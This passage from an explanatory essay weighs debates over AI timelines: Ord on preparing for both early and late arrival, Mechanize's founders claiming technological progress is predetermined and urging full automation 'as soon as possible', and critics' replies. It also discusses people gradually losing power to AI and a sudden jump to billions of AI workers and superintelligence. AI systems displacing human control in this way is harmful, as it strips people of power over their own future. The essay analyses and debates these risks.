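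Long-term research may also be useful before it is complete. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished work to AI systems that do research. Without it, those systems would have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study.

Ord wants different people to prepare for different dates. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, while those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government should not give it up. He also thinks governments do too little to prepare for early dates, and suspects that the AI safety community does too little to prepare for late ones. The evidence from 2026 is a reason to shift effort toward early dates, but it leaves enough uncertainty to justify preparing for late ones too.

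### Whether anyone can steer the outcome

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that people can predictably influence the distant future. Besiroglu, borrowing a question from Hanson, asked what someone in the 1500s could have done to improve today's world. He thought people now were even less able to exert such influence, because much more change lies ahead. Erdil recommended concentrating on the near term, for instance by giving current AI systems good values and improving institutions in general. He expected detailed plans to be obsolete by the time anyone needed them.

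His example was British planning before the Second World War. The government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks, more than it caused in Britain during the whole war. Patel replied that firebombing killed 84,000 people in Tokyo in a single night. The planners were badly wrong about the timing but right that bombers could destroy cities, so preparing was not foolish.

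Patel also argued that British abolitionists had changed history. Erdil answered that slavery ended mainly because industrial economies had less use for it, and that Russia freed its serfs without British pressure. Patel objected that slavery had flourished in Rome's relatively advanced economy. Even if Erdil is right that slavery would have ended anyway, ending it decades earlier mattered enormously to the people who were freed.

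By October 2025 the founders of Mechanize were making a stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They cite independent inventions, such as the modern process for producing aluminum, which a Frenchman and an American each discovered in 1886. They accept that governments can restrict a technology like nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but they think governments cannot restrict one with overwhelming advantages. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it.

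Drago objects that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but used it only in toys, and that subsidies supported renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. He calls the founders' position unfalsifiable because they can dismiss any abandoned technology as not decisive. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit adds that humanity might become better coordinated and choose its technologies more deliberately. Ord points to human cloning, which most researchers do not want to do. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage.

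Independent discoveries are good evidence that inventions tend to follow soon after they become possible, but they don't rule out people shifting the date by ten years or changing the order. Barnett and colleagues concede that restrictions can cause delay. Ten years would be enough for many slow investments to produce results. The founders' company also makes little sense unless effort can change the timing.

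### The dispute over speeding automation up

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, the founders wrote that they wanted full automation "as soon as possible". They expect it to bring great wealth and medical advances, so they consider delay very costly. Erdil suggested to Patel that each year of delay might result in 100 million or more deaths. At $10 million per life, a high figure he associated with Western countries, the loss would be $1 quadrillion. Besiroglu estimated the loss at tens of trillions of dollars, based on how much consumption people would give up to have automation a year earlier.

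Erdil's number of deaths looks too high, since only about 60 million people die each year, but even 60 million deaths would be a serious loss. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay that led to 60 million deaths would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations as well as people alive today would make a much smaller reduction worthwhile.

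Erdil doubts that delay would reduce the risk at all. He argued that researchers limited to the computing power of 2016 would have learned almost nothing useful about making today's models safe. This is a good objection to freezing compute for decades, but a weaker one to slowing its growth, which would still give researchers new models to study and more time with each.

Critics thought Mechanize was ignoring the dangers. Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, quotes Kulveit's complaint that the company had no sensible answer to people gradually losing power as AI replaced them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, partly defended the company because he preferred specialized AI to general superintelligence. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that Mechanize's product was one of the least specialized AI products he had heard a company pitch. Ngo's description fits better,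 since the company promised in its announcement to provide training for long tasks that lack clear criteria for success.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller largely agrees that technology shapes society but finds almost no argument in the October essay that the automated world would be good. The founders' doubts about long-range prediction should also make them less confident that it would be good.

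Mowshowitz accepted that speeding up practical automation could make sense if superintelligence were far enough away. If it is close, better training for AI agents leaves less time to prepare. The founders' success would also undermine their reason for patience, because bringing full automation forward by five years would give everyone five fewer years to prepare gradually.

### A slow path with an abrupt end

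Mowshowitz also thought that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would probably lead to superintelligence soon afterwards, even if it arrived in 2045. Erdil's own calculation allows for a sudden jump in the number of AI workers. He expects the chips of 2045 to have the computing power of about 100 billion human brains, ten times that of all humanity. If AI gained its last missing skills that year, companies could start running billions of fully capable AI workers as quickly as they could reassign the chips.

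Forethought expects the final stage to be slower if automation arrives late. If each improvement takes more time and money, automation arrives later and progress is slower afterwards. Developers will also probably automate software research before chip production, so a late acceleration may depend more on building factories. These reasons make a gentler transition more likely but do not guarantee it.

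Ord considers an abrupt acceleration credible but unlikely. If five years of progress happened in one, the smaller accidents that usually prompt new safety rules might not happen first, and a company one year behind could suddenly be many years behind. Even on a slow path, governments would therefore need emergency plans and would have to keep revising them as the technology and the leading companies changed.
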